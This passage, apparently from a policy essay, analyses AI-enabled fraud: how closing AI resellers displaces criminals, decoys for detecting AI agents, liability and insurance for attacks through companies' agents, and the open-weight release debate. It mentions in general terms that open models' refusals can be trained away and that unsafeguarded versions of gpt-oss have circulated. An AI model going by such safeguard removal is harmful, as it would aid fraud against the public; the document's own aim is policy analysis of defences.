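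Suppose a reseller supplies 1,000 fraudsters who each cheat five people a month. After the reseller closes, 300 find another one, 500 switch to an open-weight model with which they cheat four people each, and 200 give up. The number of victims falls by 30%, from 5,000 a month to 3,500. Most of that reduction comes from those who quit, so closing a single reseller would achieve much less if its customers could easily find another.

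The booter takedowns suggest that new sellers would soon appear, and many would operate from countries whose police won't help. But AI resellers, unlike booters, depend on models that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can close their accounts without anyone's permission. It can look for accounts that seem to serve hundreds of people and for payments made with stolen cards. The police can use existing laws against fraud and stolen credentials without waiting for a new AI law.

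Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that detection should come first, since nobody can disrupt an operation they haven't noticed. They want governments to fund decoys that attract AI agents, and organisations that already run decoys to start recording agents' activity. The exchange they propose would coordinate disruption as well as share alerts. Coordination matters for displacement because a criminal has fewer places to go if companies close his accounts on the same day than if they act weeks apart.

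### Liability and insurance

A company spends too little on security if other people bear the losses. Suppose an attack through its agent costs the company $2,000 and its customers $8,000. A $500 filter that prevents 0.08 attacks a year saves the company $160 and its customers $640. The company won't buy the filter to save $160, but it will if the law makes it compensate customers, because the filter then saves it $800.

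However, if half of the attacks that one company's filter stops move to similar companies, the filter reduces total harm by only $400, which is less than it costs. If the same law leads all 100 companies to buy filters, and attackers have nowhere else to go, each filter prevents $800 of harm on average. Liability therefore works better when it applies to the whole market than when one careless firm is sued.

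Courts could hardly make a company pay directly for the attacks it displaces onto others, since nobody could prove that a thief robbed one firm because another had a filter. Insurers already bear some of that cost. An insurer that covers 60 of the 100 companies would pay about $240 of the $400 in displaced losses, while one that covers five would pay about $20. Large insurers therefore have more reason to support defences that help everyone, such as decoys and shared repairs.

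The Paris Call offers only a statement of intent on liability. Its government signatories recognised the need for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders. The statement gives victims no right to compensation, and most frauds through AI agents would be too small to count as large-scale damage.

Strict liability could bankrupt a small operator for a flaw in software it didn't write. A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls, the supplier for unsafe defaults and the operator for the powers it gave the agent. De Gregorio raises the harder case of developers who publish a model's weights and can't see or control what people do with the model. He argues that broad duties to prevent misuse favour closed models, so developers who test carefully and disclose what they find should get some protection from lawsuits.

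### Should developers release open-weight models?

How much refusals, monitoring and account bans achieve depends partly on which open-weight models criminals can use instead.

Supporters of restriction emphasise that a release is permanent. De Gregorio points out that once people can run a model themselves, the developer can no longer limit or monitor its use, and anyone with modest resources can train away its refusals. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it. Licences that forbid misuse are also hard to enforce.

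One developer's caution also achieves little if another releases a similar model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests. In those tests, the company trained the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have since appeared.

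OpenAI's comparison is reasonable for a single release, because a criminal gains little from a second model as good as the first. But it can mislead over many releases. If each of 20 models is only 5% more useful to criminals than the one before, no single release is a substantial step, but the last model is more than two and a half times as useful to them as the starting model.

Supporters of openness reply that the same models help honest people, including defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Independent researchers can examine the model's weaknesses directly. Nobody can withdraw it, whereas foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models lost access in June 2026. The economic benefit is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% to national economies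 in the long run, but acknowledge little direct evidence for AI models.

Restriction can also displace honest users. Rescorla warns that a model trained by an untrustworthy developer may behave maliciously even on the user's own computer, and considers it critical that trusted developers offer open models as well as hosted ones. If they offered only hosted models, a company that needs a private model would have to get it from someone else. He also argues that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because the open models they already have are good enough for many purposes. Governments should therefore focus on limiting the harm from misuse, for example by making fraudulent payments easier to stop.

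The two sides disagree partly about quantities that nobody has measured well. Suppose releasing a model would enable $10 million of new crime a month and bring honest users $4 million a month in benefits. A six-month delay would prevent $60 million of harm and forgo $24 million in benefits. If a rival releases an equally good model after two months, criminals and honest users can both switch to it, so the delay prevents only $20 million of harm and forgoes $8 million in benefits. Waiting is still worthwhile for society, but the developer that waited loses users to its rival, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. If the model would do more to repair software than to attack it, the delay would be a mistake with or without a rival.

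As with safeguards on closed models, the case for restriction is strongest when a model would give many people a dangerous ability they can't get elsewhere, provided other developers restrict similar models too.

Several proposals would treat more and less dangerous models differently. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users. De Gregorio would restrict particular dangerous capabilities instead of whole models, though he admits that separating them is technically difficult. The EU's AI Act is already somewhat selective. According to De Gregorio, it exempts free and open-source models from most duties unless they pose systemic risk, but in 2025 it was unclear whether publishing only the weights was enough to qualify. The developers that signed the Paris Call acknowledged the danger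 of people removing safeguards and the benefits of open weights, but did not agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

A developer could also give trusted defenders early access to a model and publish its weights after they have had time to fix the flaws it finds. The published model would be less useful for attacking repaired systems. A small clinic that hadn't installed the fixes would still be exposed, and attackers might be more likely to find it once better-protected targets became harder to break into.
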